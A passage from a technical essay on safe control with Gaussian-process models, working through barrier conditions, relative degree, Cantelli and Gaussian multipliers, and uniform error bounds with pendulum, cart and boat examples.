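The numerical estimate errs in the opposite direction because a grid can miss the steepest point. The number of samples also limits how small a failure probability the estimate can support. For example, showing with 95% confidence that a constant fails less than once in 10,000 draws takes about 30,000 draws without a failure. The right constant for the vehicle therefore probably lies between the two curves, but the simulation doesn't determine where.

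A designer can also take L from physics. Lederer and colleagues note that simplified physical models often provide such a bound, and *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) calls a bounded Lipschitz constant a weak assumption for many control systems. For the pendulum, a rough lower limit on the length l is enough. If l is at least 0.5, the slope is at most 20. This bound doesn't depend on the kernel, and it is much smaller than the formula's value when s is large.

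### When the machine is rougher than the kernel

Dhiman and colleagues call the assumptions of their lemma mild and reasonable, partly because a suitable choice of kernel satisfies the one about derivatives. This is correct for functions drawn from the Gaussian process, which are the functions the probability 1 − δ_L refers to. Choosing a smooth kernel does not guarantee that the machine's actual dynamics are smooth.

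Dry friction is a common example of dynamics for which no Lipschitz constant L is valid. Suppose friction slows a sliding block by 2 metres per second squared. The acceleration is −2 when the block moves forward and +2 when it moves backward, so it jumps by 4 as the velocity passes through zero. Between −0.001 and 0.001 metres per second, the average slope has a magnitude of 2,000 per second, and this grows without limit as the two velocities get closer to zero. Switching between two gears can cause a similar jump.

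Contact can be as harmful even where a Lipschitz constant exists. When a 1 kg cart presses against a spring bumper with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, its acceleration changes by 10,000 m/s² for each metre of compression. Data from the open track do not show this effect.

The choice of kernel also affects the chance constraint itself, regardless of hold time. Suppose the boat has measured a current of 0.8 metres per second at 6, 7 and 8 metres, with the usual noise of 0.1. At 8.5 metres a side channel joins and abruptly raises the current to 1.6. The table shows what four models, all with σ_f = 1 and ℓ = 2, predict at 9 metres before the boat takes another reading. The last two columns assume a known gain of 1, p̃ = 0.95 and no margin.

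| Kernel | Mean (m/s) | Standard deviation (m/s) | Probability of a current of 1.6 or more | Largest admitted u (m/s) | True CBC at that u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.2% | −0.71 | −0.39 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 2.3% | −0.93 | −0.17 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 4.2% | −1.05 | −0.05 |
| Matérn 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 8.0% | −1.29 | 0.19 |

The same readings make the faster current almost impossible under the smoothest model and fairly ordinary under the roughest. Only the Matérn 1/2 model rejects every action that would violate the barrier condition, and it is the one whose samples have no Lipschitz constant, so the hold-time guarantee excludes it. The Matérn 3/2 model comes close. (The length-scale doesn't have quite the same meaning in each kernel, so a designer who fitted it to data would get somewhat different figures.)

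Da Costa and colleagues recommend samples that are only as smooth as the problem requires, because extra smoothness leads to overconfidence. Their example is solving partial differential equations, but the argument also applies to learned dynamics. The squared exponential kernel is an extreme case, since a sample's values on any short interval determine the whole sample. Under that model, precise readings from a calm stretch of the channel would in principle determine the current at the weir.

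Enough data may not correct for the smoothness that the squared exponential kernel assumes. Lederer and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process with this type of kernel can learn any continuous function with arbitrary precision. This is consistent with its samples being infinitely differentiable, because a smooth function can come arbitrarily close to one with corners. But closeness in value doesn't limit the slope, and the hold time depends on the slope. The result also doesn't cover functions with jumps, because they aren't continuous, and the boat can collect data from beyond a jump only by going there.

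A designer who knows where the roughness lies can build it into the model. The designer can multiply together separate kernels for each coordinate, for example a Matérn 3/2 kernel for velocity and a squared exponential for position. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the samples then have a different smoothness along each axis. The designer can also include the friction term as a known function with an uncertain coefficient, which gives every sample a jump at zero velocity. The model can then learn the size of the jump from data on both sides. The samples are still not Lipschitz across the jump, so the hold-time formula applies only while the velocity keeps its sign, and the controller would have to check again before the velocity reaches zero.

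## What changes when the action affects safety only through higher derivatives?

The boat and the cart obey a commanded velocity, so a new action changes ḣ at once. Many machines respond to a force or a torque instead, which changes their acceleration and leaves the velocity at that moment as it was. The pendulum that Khojasteh and colleagues simulate is one of them. Its state consists of the angle θ from the hanging position and the angular velocity ω, and with unit mass and length and a gravity of 10 it obeys

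θ̇ = ω, ω̇ = −10 sin θ + u.

The pendulum must stay out of the range between 22.5° and 67.5°. The barrier function for this is

h = cos 22.5° − cos(θ − 45°),

and its rate of change, ḣ = sin(θ − 45°)ω, doesn't contain the torque u.

Suppose the pendulum is at 75° and swinging down towards the forbidden range at 0.2 radians per second. Then h is 0.058 and ḣ is −0.1. With α(h) = 4h, the ordinary CBC is 0.13 for every torque, so the test would allow even a torque of −20, the most extreme that the exploration policy proposes. That torque drives the pendulum into the forbidden range in 0.09 seconds. The CBC turns negative within the first hundredth of a second, and no torque can raise it at that moment.

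### Relative degree and the second-order condition

The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it in time before the action appears. For the pendulum it is two:

ḧ = cos(θ − 45°)ω² + sin(θ − 45°)(−10 sin θ + u).

Khojasteh and colleagues handle such systems with an exponential control barrier function, which Nguyen and Sreenath introduced in 2016 for known dynamics. For relative degree two, the designer picks two positive rates a₁ and a₂ and requires

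CBC⁽²⁾ = ḧ + (a₁ + a₂)ḣ + a₁a₂h ≥ 0.

The argument for this condition is the first-order argument applied twice. Let ν = ḣ + a₁h. Then CBC⁽²⁾ equals ν̇ + a₂ν, so keeping it non-negative keeps ν at or above ν(0)e^(−a₂t). If ν starts at zero or more, it stays there. Since ν ≥ 0 means ḣ ≥ −a₁h, which is the ordinary barrier condition, h also stays non-negative if it starts non-negative.

With both rates at 4 per second, the pendulum at 75° has CBC⁽²⁾ = 0.5u − 4.67. The controller must apply a torque of at least 9.3, slightly less than the 9.7 that would balance gravity.

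The argument requires ν ≥ 0 at the start, and this shrinks the safe set. At 75° the pendulum may swing down at no more than 0.46 radians per second. If it is faster, the guarantee doesn't apply, although the angle itself is still allowed. A larger a₁ admits faster approaches, so the designer has to choose a₁ ≥ −ḣ(0)/h(0). (Khojasteh and colleagues print this condition with the negative eigenvalue −a₁ in place of a₁, which would require h to be growing from the start.)

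### Why the learned condition is not Gaussian

When the dynamics are unknown, the controller has to build ḧ out of learned functions. Write L_f h = ∇h·f for the rate at which h changes under the drift alone. For relative degree two this is all of ḣ, and

CBC⁽²⁾ = ∇(L_f h)·F(x)ū + k₂L_f h + k₁h,

where k₁ = a₁a₂ and k₂ = a₁ + a₂. Both F and the gradient of L_f h come from the Gaussian process, and the condition multiplies them.

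For the pendulum, let f₁ and f₂ be the learned drifts of the angle and the angular velocity, and g₁ and g₂ the learned effects of the torque on each. Then

CBC⁽²⁾ = (cos(θ − 45°)f₁ + sin(θ − 45°)∂f₁/∂θ)(f₁ + g₁u) + sin(θ − 45°)(∂f₁/∂ω)(f₂ + g₂u) + k₂ sin(θ − 45°)f₁ + k₁h.

In the true pendulum, f₁ = ω and g₁ = 0, which recovers the earlier formula. In the learned model, f₁ appears squared, and the slope ∂f₁/∂ω multiplies the angular acceleration. Sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, but products and squares are not. For example, the square of a Gaussian variable is never negative and has a long tail on only one side.

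### Computing the mean and variance

The distribution has no convenient formula, but its mean and variance do when the relative degree is two. Dhiman and colleagues compute them by differentiating a scalar Gaussian process and taking the inner product of two Gaussian vectors.

1. Find the distribution of L_f h. Since ∇h is known, this is a Gaussian process with mean ∇hᵀM_k(x)[1; 0]. Its covariance between x and x′ is the top-left entry of B_k(x, x′) times ∇h(x)ᵀA∇h(x′).
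2. Differentiate it to get v = ∇(L_f h). Differentiation is linear, so v is Gaussian as well. Its mean is the gradient of the mean, and its covariance matrix Σ_v contains the mixed second derivatives of the covariance. The kernel must be smooth enough for these to exist.
3. Find the covariance C between v and the predicted rate of change w = F(x)ū by differentiating the covariance between L_f h and w.
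4. Combine v and w. With means v̄ and w̄, their inner product has

   mean v̄ᵀw̄ + tr C,

   variance v̄ᵀΣ_w v̄ + w̄ᵀΣ_v w̄ + 2w̄ᵀCv̄ + tr(Σ_vΣ_w) + tr(C²).
5. Add the remaining terms. The mean gains k₁h and k₂ times the mean of L_f h. The variance gains k₂² times the variance of L_f h, and 2k₂ times its covariance with the inner product.

The vector w is linear in ū, so C is linear in ū and Σ_w is quadratic in ū. The mean of CBC⁽²⁾ is therefore linear in ū and its variance is quadratic, as for relative degree one. The controller can therefore use a second-order cone program again.

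Both papers omit the term tr(Σ_vΣ_w) from the variance in step 4, much as Long and colleagues omit a term from their formula for uncertain barriers. If v and w are independent scalars with mean zero and standard deviation 1, their product has variance 1, but the printed formula gives zero, so the controller would treat the product as exactly known. The missing term matters most early in learning, when both factors are uncertain and their estimated means are small. Both papers cite a general result on quadratic forms that gives the term if one squares the matrix before taking the trace.

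Some systems have a relative degree above two. A pendulum that its motor drives through a soft spring, for example, has relative degree four. For relative degree three, the controller would have to differentiate L_f²h, which is already a product of Gaussian quantities, and multiply again. The two operations above no longer suffice because they need Gaussian inputs. Dhiman and colleagues suggest using Monte Carlo sampling instead, by drawing many versions of the dynamics from the posterior, computing the condition for each, and taking the average and spread of the results.

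The same batch of samples can be used for every action, because CBC⁽ʳ⁾ is the inner product of ū with a random vector that doesn't depend on the action. The controller needs only the mean and covariance of that vector. The stated probability doesn't account for the sampling error in these estimates. With 1,000 samples, the estimated standard deviation of a Gaussian quantity is typically off by about 2%, and the error is larger for a distribution with long tails.

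### A test that needs only the mean and variance

Dhiman and colleagues replace the normal quantile with the multiplier from Cantelli's inequality, as Long and colleagues later did for uncertain barriers. The inequality follows from a short argument. Let Y be the amount by which the CBC falls below its mean μ, so that Y has mean zero and variance s². For any positive t and b, Y can be at least t only if (Y + b)² is at least (t + b)². By Markov's inequality,

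P(Y ≥ t) ≤ (s² + b²)/(t + b)².

The right side is smallest at b = s²/t, where it equals Cantelli's bound, s²/(s² + t²). Requiring this to be at most 1 − p̃ at t = μ − ζ gives

μ − ζ ≥ √(p̃/(1 − p̃)) s.

The table compares this test with the Gaussian one for the pendulum at 75°. The values are for a model that predicts the correct acceleration on average, with standard deviations of 1 in the drift term f₂ and 0.05 in the torque's effect g₂, and with ζ set to zero. Both tests use the same mean and standard deviation, so that only the multiplier differs.

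| Threshold p̃ | Gaussian multiplier | Cantelli multiplier | Smallest admitted torque, Gaussian | Smallest admitted torque, Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 2.00 | 10.3 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 1.645 | 4.36 | 11.2 | 14.8 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 9.95 | 12.1 | 25.4 |

If the exploration policy draws torques uniformly between −20 and 20, the Gaussian test at 95% admits 22% of them and the Cantelli test admits 13%. At 99%, the Gaussian test admits 20% and the Cantelli test admits none. A motor limited to that range would then have no admissible torque under the Cantelli test, even though it could easily hold the pendulum up.

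A stronger motor doesn't always help, because a larger torque also adds uncertainty. When the machine needs torque to stay safe, a torque can pass the safety test only if the standard deviation of the input gain g₂ is less than its mean divided by the multiplier. At 99%, the standard deviation must be below about 10% of the mean for the Cantelli test, but only below 43% for the Gaussian test. Early in learning, the estimate of g₂ may not be that precise.

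Cantelli's inequality can't be improved for distributions in general, because it holds with equality for a variable that takes only two values, one of them rare and far below the mean. A quadratic function of Gaussian variables has a different distribution. If the CBC is a constant minus the square of a zero-mean Gaussian variable, for example, the correct multiplier is 2.01 at 95% and 3.98 at 99%, less than half of Cantelli's in each case. The normal quantile would be too small, and using it at 99% would let the condition fail 3.8% of the time. The pendulum's condition contains such a negative square when the pendulum is more than 90° from the centre of the forbidden range, because cos(θ − 45°) is then negative.

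### When the kinematics are known

For many machines, the controller can avoid Cantelli's inequality. For a pendulum, θ̇ = ω is the definition of angular velocity, so the model doesn't need to learn it. If the model takes f₁ = ω and g₁ = 0 as given, L_f h and its gradient are known exactly. The only uncertain part of CBC⁽²⁾ is then sin(θ − 45°)(f₂ + g₂u), which is linear in the unknown functions. The condition is therefore Gaussian again, and the Gaussian columns of the table apply.

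The matrix variate model can represent this case with a prior mean of [ω 0] in the first row of F and a matrix A whose only non-zero entry corresponds to the angular velocity. Dhiman and colleagues instead give their pendulum a prior mean of zero and random matrices A and B, so their controller learns the definition of angular velocity from data and needs the larger multiplier. The same simplification works for any mechanical system in which h depends only on position, the rates of change of position are known functions of the state, and forces affect only the accelerations. It doesn't help when those rates are uncertain, or for most systems of relative degree three or more.

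### Holding the action between checks

The earlier hold-time formula relied on the Lipschitz constants of the terms in the first-order CBC. For higher relative degrees, Dhiman and colleagues move the margin from the condition to the barrier. The controller uses h − ζ_b in place of h, for some small ζ_b, and may hold an action for

τ ≤ (1/L) ln(1 + Lζ_b/(L_h‖ẋ‖)).

During that time the state can't move far enough to reduce h by more than ζ_b. For the pendulum at 75° with a torque of 11.2, L = 10, L_h = 0.5 and ζ_b = 0.01, the formula gives 12 milliseconds. This is very cautious, since under that torque the pendulum turns back after 0.13 seconds, when h has fallen by only 0.006. The formula is so cautious because it uses the length of the whole vector ẋ, which here is mostly angular acceleration, while h depends only on the angle.

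The proof assumes that h is at least ζ_b at every check. The second-order condition would ensure this if it held continuously, but the controller enforces it only at the checks, with no margin for the time in between. The proof therefore covers a single hold that starts with h ≥ ζ_b, but doesn't show that h ≥ ζ_b when the next hold starts.

### What the designer has to know beforehand

The method requires knowing the relative degree, a valid h and suitable gains, even though the controller doesn't know the machine's dynamics. Khojasteh and colleagues justify this on the grounds that robotics engineers usually know what class of system they have but not its masses, moments of inertia or higher-order effects. They leave finding the relative degree and a proper barrier function to future work.

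This assumption is reasonable for a pendulum but strong in general. The relative degree depends on some effects being exactly zero, which data can't confirm. The learned model doesn't satisfy the assumption either. In the simulation by Dhiman and colleagues, the prior leaves g₁ uncertain, so in almost every function drawn from the posterior the torque changes the angle directly. Such a pendulum has relative degree one, and its ḧ contains terms that the formula for CBC⁽²⁾ omits.

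h is valid only if every state has an action that satisfies the condition, and whether such an action exists depends on the unknown quantities. With a torque limit of 20, the motor can hold a 1 kg pendulum at the upper edge of the forbidden range. If the pendulum weighs 2.5 kg, holding it there takes a torque of 23, and no controller can stop it from falling in. Even with the 1 kg pendulum, the torque doesn't affect ḧ at 225°, the point farthest from the forbidden range, because sin(θ − 45°) is zero there. If the pendulum passes this point at more than 5.5 radians per second, CBC⁽²⁾ is negative for every torque. The designer would therefore have to restrict the states for which h is meant to work.

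Designers sometimes change h so that more of the inputs appear in its first derivative. For their car-like vehicle, Dhiman and colleagues use

h = 0.7(d² − r²) + 0.3 cos(θ − φ),

where d is the distance to the centre of an obstacle of radius r, θ the vehicle's heading and φ the direction from the obstacle to the vehicle. Without the cosine, ḣ would contain the speed but not the steering. The added term also changes which states count as safe. With r = 1, a vehicle that faces the obstacle must stay 1.2 units from its centre, but one that faces away has h ≥ 0 down to 0.76 units, which is inside the obstacle. The radius in the formula therefore has to be larger than the real one.

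### High-order barrier functions

Exponential barrier functions use constant rates a₁ and a₂. High-order control barrier functions, a more general form, replace them with increasing functions α₁ and α₂ that may be curved. For relative degree two the condition becomes

ḧ + α₁′(h)ḣ + α₂(ḣ + α₁(h)) ≥ 0.

Dhiman and colleagues leave the combination with Gaussian processes to future work, but the case where α₂ is linear needs no new theory. If its slope is a₂, the condition has the same form as before, except that k₂ equals α₁′(h) + a₂ and a₂α₁(h) replaces k₁h. Both are known numbers at the current state, so the five steps still give the mean and variance. Unless the kinematics are known, a nonlinear α₂ is harder because its argument contains the uncertain ḣ.

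### Gaussian process barrier states

*Gaussian Process Barrier States for Safe Trajectory Optimization and Control* (Almubarak, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) adds a variable to the state so that the designer needs neither the relative degree nor dynamics that are affine in the action. This variable, the barrier state z, tracks B(h) shifted by a constant, where B is a function such as 1/h that becomes infinite as h falls to zero. A trajectory that starts safe stays safe if and only if z remains finite, so the designer looks for a controller that keeps the enlarged system bounded. Several constraints can share one barrier state.

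The rate of change of z is linear in the unknown dynamics, so for a known state and action it is Gaussian, whatever the relative degree. To allow for model error, Almubarak and colleagues add a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean rate and require z to stay bounded even when it grows at this higher rate. They conclude that the true z is bounded at all times with the chosen probability, but they take the multiple from the normal quantile, which bounds the rate with that probability only at a single moment.

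Torque still affects the angle only after a delay. With B = 1/h, the pendulum at 75° has a barrier state that grows at about 30 per second whatever the torque, because ż depends on ω and not on u. The controller can keep z finite only by planning ahead. Almubarak and colleagues plan with differential dynamic programming, which repeatedly improves a whole trajectory. Predicting several steps ahead feeds uncertain states back into the model, so the predictions are no longer Gaussian, and the method approximates them with a first-order Taylor expansion. This replaces Cantelli's inequality, which is loose but always valid, with an approximation whose error they don't bound. The method also no longer solves a single convex program to find the nearest safe action at each check.

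Model errors also have a larger effect near the boundary. With B = 1/h, the standard deviation of ż is proportional to 1/h², so halving h quadruples it. This is consistent with a simulation in which a wheeled robot on an obstacle course drove through narrow gaps when it used the true model but kept further from the obstacles when it used the learned one.

Almubarak and colleagues correctly criticise the method of Dhiman and colleagues for assuming a known relative degree. They also object that it has to learn n(1 + m) independent Gaussian processes, but this applies to the simplest alternative that Dhiman and colleagues considered, not to their matrix variate model.

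## Does the stated probability of safety hold?

A threshold of p̃ = 0.99 means that, under the model, one action satisfies the barrier condition at one check with a probability of 99%. Dhiman and colleagues extend this claim to the interval until the next check, which multiplies the probability by 1 − δ_L. Their theorem covers one interval at a time, but an operator cares about the probability that the machine stays safe for the whole run.

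### From one check to a whole run

Suppose a run has 100 intervals and the condition holds in each with a probability of 99%. If failures are independent, the probability that it holds throughout the run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Without assuming independence, the union bound shows only that the probability of at least one failure is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1, which gives no guarantee of safety.

A failed condition doesn't necessarily lead to an accident. With the cart at 0.6 metres, the CBC is negative if the velocity exceeds 0.4 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second, the cart moves less than 3 centimetres during a hold of 0.053 seconds, and the controller can still slow it down at the next check. The accident rate may therefore be much lower than these figures suggest, except near the end of the track, where the cart has little room to recover.

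The designer can recover a guarantee for the whole run by dividing the permitted failure probability among the checks. The table shows this division for a 99% guarantee, using the cart's two sets of uncertainties. It omits δ_L, which must also be divided unless one Lipschitz constant covers the entire run.

| Checks in the run | Failure probability per check | Normal multiplier | Cantelli multiplier | Largest admitted u before the new data | Largest admitted u after the new data |
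|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.33 | 9.95 | −0.321 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 3.72 | 100 | −0.630 | −0.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 4.75 | 1,000 | −0.891 | −0.088 |

At 19 checks per second, 10,000 checks take about nine minutes. The normal multiplier only doubles between one check and 10,000, so a guarantee for the whole run is practical if the model is accurate. That guarantee relies on the Gaussian model being right about events with a probability of one in a million. The Cantelli multiplier grows a hundredfold over the same range. Using it for a pendulum that needs torque to stay safe would require knowing the input gain to within 0.1%, which rules out the Cantelli approach for most learned systems of relative degree two.

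The 0.37 figure lies between two extremes. The probability for the run is 0.99 if the 100 conditions all hold or all fail together, and it can be zero if no two failures ever happen together. A learned model's errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated, which favours a value closer to 0.99.

The lower bound of 0.37 holds without assuming independence if the controller measures ẋ exactly and the prior is right. Exact measurements show after each check whether the condition held, and the next posterior takes this into account. Given that all earlier checks succeeded, the next one then succeeds with a probability of at least 0.99, so these bounds can be multiplied. This argument fails with noisy measurements, because they don't establish with certainty that the earlier checks succeeded.

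### Barrier functions in discrete time

Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, use a similar product for systems that move in discrete steps, with a new, independent random disturbance at each step. Their controller looks for an action that satisfies

P(h(x_next) ≥ a h(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. If the current state is safe, the next one is safe with a probability of at least 1 − δ, whatever happened before. Over H steps the system therefore stays safe with a probability of at least (1 − δ)^H. The horizon has to be finite, because an unbounded disturbance will eventually push the state out of the safe set under any controller.

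This result doesn't transfer directly to learned dynamics, because an error in the learned drift is the same each time the machine returns to a state, whereas a gust of wind is new at every step.

Checking the condition exactly requires the distribution of the disturbance, so Mestres and colleagues derive four tests that need less information. One applies Markov's inequality, using the mean of h at the next step and an upper limit on h. Another applies Cantelli's inequality, using the mean and variance of h at the next step. The other two use recorded disturbances. The Hoeffding test averages over them, and the scenario test requires the action to satisfy the condition for every one.

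The experiment simulated a four-legged robot in a corridor 1 metre wide, with 400 runs per method. With 20 steps and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed probability that a whole run is safe is only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so up to 88% of runs could be unsafe. For the two sample-based tests, even this guarantee holds with only 80% confidence. In practice, far fewer than 88% of runs were unsafe with each of the four tests.

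A useful guarantee, such as a 95% probability of safety over 20 steps, would require δ = 0.0026. This raises the Cantelli multiplier from 3 to 19.7 and the number of recorded disturbances needed for the scenario test from 113 to about 4,400. Even at δ = 0.1, the Cantelli test failed to find an action once the disturbance had a standard deviation of 0.16 metres.

Mestres and colleagues also tested a real Unitree GO2 robot on a slanted, slippery ramp. They first recorded disturbances over 5,000 steps. A barrier filter that ignored the disturbance consistently let the robot leave the safe set. The Hoeffding filter kept it inside in four of five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

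### One bound for all states

A uniform error bound avoids counting checks. It requires that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ β s(x) for all x at once,

where m and s are the posterior mean and standard deviation. If this single event occurs, every later check that uses the bound is correct, however many there are. The controller keeps the same cone constraint and replaces c(p̃) with β.

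The simplest derivation uses a finite set of states. The probability that a Gaussian variable lies more than β standard deviations from its mean is at most e^(−β²/2). By the union bound, the probability that this happens at any of M states is at most M e^(−β²/2), which equals δ when β = √(2 ln(M/δ)). Dividing the boat's 10-metre channel into 1-centimetre steps gives M = 1,000, so β is 4.45 for δ = 0.05, compared with 1.645 for a single check at 95%. A Lipschitz constant extends the bound to the states between the grid points.

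If the model keeps learning, the bound also has to hold for every new posterior. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the t-th posterior a share 6δ/(π²t²) of the failure probability, and these shares add up to δ. At the hundredth update, the boat's multiplier is 6.26. Dividing a 5% failure probability among 100 single checks gives a multiplier of only 3.29, so this method is less conservative for a short run with a reliable prior. A uniform bound is better suited to a model that the designer trains once and uses indefinitely, or to claims about states the machine hasn't reached.

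### Dynamics drawn from a prior or fixed with a bounded norm

The derivation on the grid is Bayesian. It treats the unknown function as a draw from the Gaussian process prior, so its 95% refers to machines drawn from that prior. A frequentist derivation treats the function as fixed and only the measurement noise as random. If an engineer repeated the experiment on the same machine, the frequentist bound would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions.

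A frequentist bound still has to restrict the function, because an arbitrary function could take any value between the measured points. The usual assumption is that f belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) and that its norm is at most a known number B. The RKHS contains weighted sums of kernel functions, Σ cᵢk(x, xᵢ), and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is Σ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). Bounding the norm also limits the function's values, since |f(x)| ≤ B√k(x, x).

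The norm depends on how well the function matches the kernel. The boat's squared exponential kernel has ℓ = 2 metres and σ_f = 1. If the current has a Gaussian-shaped bump 1 metre per second high with a width parameter of 2 metres, the bump's norm is 1. The norm rises to 1.26 at a width of 1.5 metres and to 2.36 at 1.42 metres, and below √2 metres it is not finite. Making the bump slightly narrower can therefore push its norm above a bound that looked generous.

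Srinivas and colleagues analyse both settings and point out that neither result includes the other. A sample from the prior has an infinite norm with probability one. In the expansion of a sample in the kernel's eigenfunctions, the i-th coefficient is √λᵢ zᵢ, where λᵢ is an eigenvalue and zᵢ a standard normal variable. The squared norm is the sum of the squared coefficients, each divided by λᵢ, which equals Σ zᵢ². For a kernel with infinitely many positive eigenvalues, this sum is infinite because each term is 1 on average.

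The frequentist theorem therefore does not apply to functions drawn from the prior. The Bayesian theorem also does not cover any particular function of bounded norm, because the set of all such functions has prior probability zero.

Dhiman and colleagues use the Bayesian setting and leave a frequentist version to future work. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that robust control needs the frequentist setting because the controller has to work for one fixed machine. This is a good reason to prefer the frequentist setting if the designer can justify a value of B.

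### The multipliers

In the frequentist setting, Srinivas and colleagues obtained a bound with very large constants. Chowdhury and Gopalan improved it considerably in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017). Both bounds contain the maximum information gain γ, the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/σ²) over all ways of placing the measurements, where K is the kernel matrix of the measurements and σ² is the noise variance. γ is hard to compute, so users generally replace it with a looser upper bound. Fiedler and colleagues avoid this step by using K for the actual measurements.

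The table compares the bounds for one of their experiments, which had 50 measurements on the interval from −1 to 1, B = 2 and δ = 0.1. R = 0.5 means that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. The value γ = 7.4 follows from the published multiplier and is a lower limit for the maximum.

| Bound | Assumption | Multiplier on the standard deviation | Value |
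|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, M = 1,000 states, t = 50 | Drawn from the prior | √(2 ln(Mt²π²/(6δ))) | 5.9 |
| Srinivas and colleagues, t = 50 | Norm at most B, bounded noise | √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)) | 730 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | Norm at most B | B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))) | 4.3 |
| Fiedler and colleagues | Norm at most B | B + R√(ln det(K + λ̄I) + 2 ln(1/δ)) | 4.2 |

Here λ is the noise variance assumed in the regression, and λ̄ is the larger of λ and 1. Srinivas and colleagues write B for the limit on the squared norm, so their formula has 2B instead of 2B². The multipliers apply to slightly different standard deviations. For example, Chowdhury and Gopalan need an assumed noise variance of 1 + 2/N for N measurements, which gives a larger posterior standard deviation than a small noise variance would.

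Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 random functions and 10,000 datasets for each. The average multiplier was 4.20 for δ = 0.1, 4.45 for 0.01 and 4.88 for 0.0001. The bound contained the whole function in every repetition, so it was still conservative. At 95%, the formula gives a multiplier of about 4.28, which is 2.6 times the 1.645 used for a single check. This multiplier would lower the cart's limit from −0.180 to −0.767 before the new data, and from 0.068 to −0.064 after the new data.

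The printed theorem has an error that matters for accurate sensors. Fiedler and colleagues state that it holds for any λ, but it fails when λ is small. Take a single state with k = 1 and a true value of zero, and one measurement with noise of standard deviation 0.5. For λ = 0.01, B = 2 and δ = 0.1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.0995 and the multiplier 3.15, so the permitted error is 0.31. The actual error exceeds this with a probability of 53%, not 10%. The formula is sound for λ of at least 1, and

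B + (R/√λ)√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

is valid for every λ. If λ were equal to the experiment's true noise variance of 0.25, this version would give at least 6.4 instead of 4.2.

Bounds computed from the actual data are typically tighter than those based on information gain, as *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) also notes, and a controller can refine them as it collects more data. Fiedler and colleagues give a second bound without the determinant, but it holds only if the measurement points don't depend on the noise. An exploring controller picks its next action using earlier noisy readings, so it needs the theorem with the determinant, which allows this dependence and holds for all dataset sizes at once.

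Many control researchers have simply picked a constant multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues object that this voids the guarantee, because no one has derived the constant from properties of the machine.

### A barrier function that includes the error bound

In *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020) learn control-affine dynamics together with a statistical bound on the model's accuracy. Using this bound, they compute a control barrier function that accounts for the remaining uncertainty, and derive a lower bound on the probability that the system meets its safety specification. Their example is a jet engine.

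Dhiman and colleagues start from a given barrier function h. Jagtap and colleagues instead look for a suitable one after the learning step, so they can find out before the run whether the model is accurate enough for any to exist. Their approach doesn't by itself make the initial data collection safe.

### When the length-scale comes from the same data

All these bounds take the kernel as given. But engineers usually choose the length-scale that makes the measured data most likely, then use the same data to compute the posterior. Fiedler and colleagues say their results don't cover this procedure.

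The boat example shows how badly this can go wrong. After three readings of 0.8 metres per second at 6, 7 and 8 metres, the most likely length-scale is infinite, which means a constant current. Using that length-scale reduces the standard deviation at 9 metres from 0.32 to 0.06, which puts the current of 1.6 beyond the side channel almost 14 standard deviations above the mean. But the data are only about 11 times as likely under a constant current as under ℓ = 2, which is far from enough to rule out the shorter length-scale.

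Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect by drawing functions with a length-scale of 0.2 and fitting a model with 0.5. For δ = 0.1, the bound failed at a rate above δ for 2 of 50 functions. For δ = 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, the number rose to 6, 12 and 13. They found no excess failures when they generated the functions from weighted sums of kernels instead of an orthonormal basis. A bound can therefore look reliable in simulation just because the test functions are too easy.

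A length-scale that is too short is less dangerous. Fiedler and colleagues claim that the theorem then holds unchanged, but B may have to increase. A bump with a width of 10 metres has norm 1 for ℓ = 10 and norm 1.89 for ℓ = 2. Dividing the length-scale by r can multiply the norm by up to r^(d/2), where d is the number of state components. For a system with five components, halving the length-scale may require a B 5.7 times as large.

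They also offer a robust bound for designers who know only the largest difference between the assumed kernel and the true one. The method multiplies this difference, 0.59 in the same experiment, by the number of measurements and adds the result to the noise variance. The bound contained every function, but its average width was about 95. The norm limit of 2 already confines each function to the range from −2 to 2, so the bound adds no information.

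In 2022, Capone, Lederer and Hirche derived uniform error bounds for Gaussian processes with unknown hyperparameters. A natural fix of this kind is to replace the fitted length-scale with a range that contains the true one with high probability, and then use the shortest length-scale in that range. The probability that the range misses the true length-scale is added to δ. For the boat, the range would probably still include ℓ = 2, because the evidence against it is weak.

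### When nobody knows the norm

Data can't give an upper limit on the true function's norm without further assumptions, because a narrow bump between two measurements can increase the norm without changing any reading. With exact readings, they do give a lower limit, which is the norm of the smallest-norm function through all the points. A designer who uses this lower limit as B will usually set B too low.

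Srinivas and colleagues suggest starting with a guess and doubling it when necessary. That is reasonable in optimisation, where a wrong guess only reduces performance. But if a machine starts with a guess that is too low, it may have an accident before there is any reason to double the guess.

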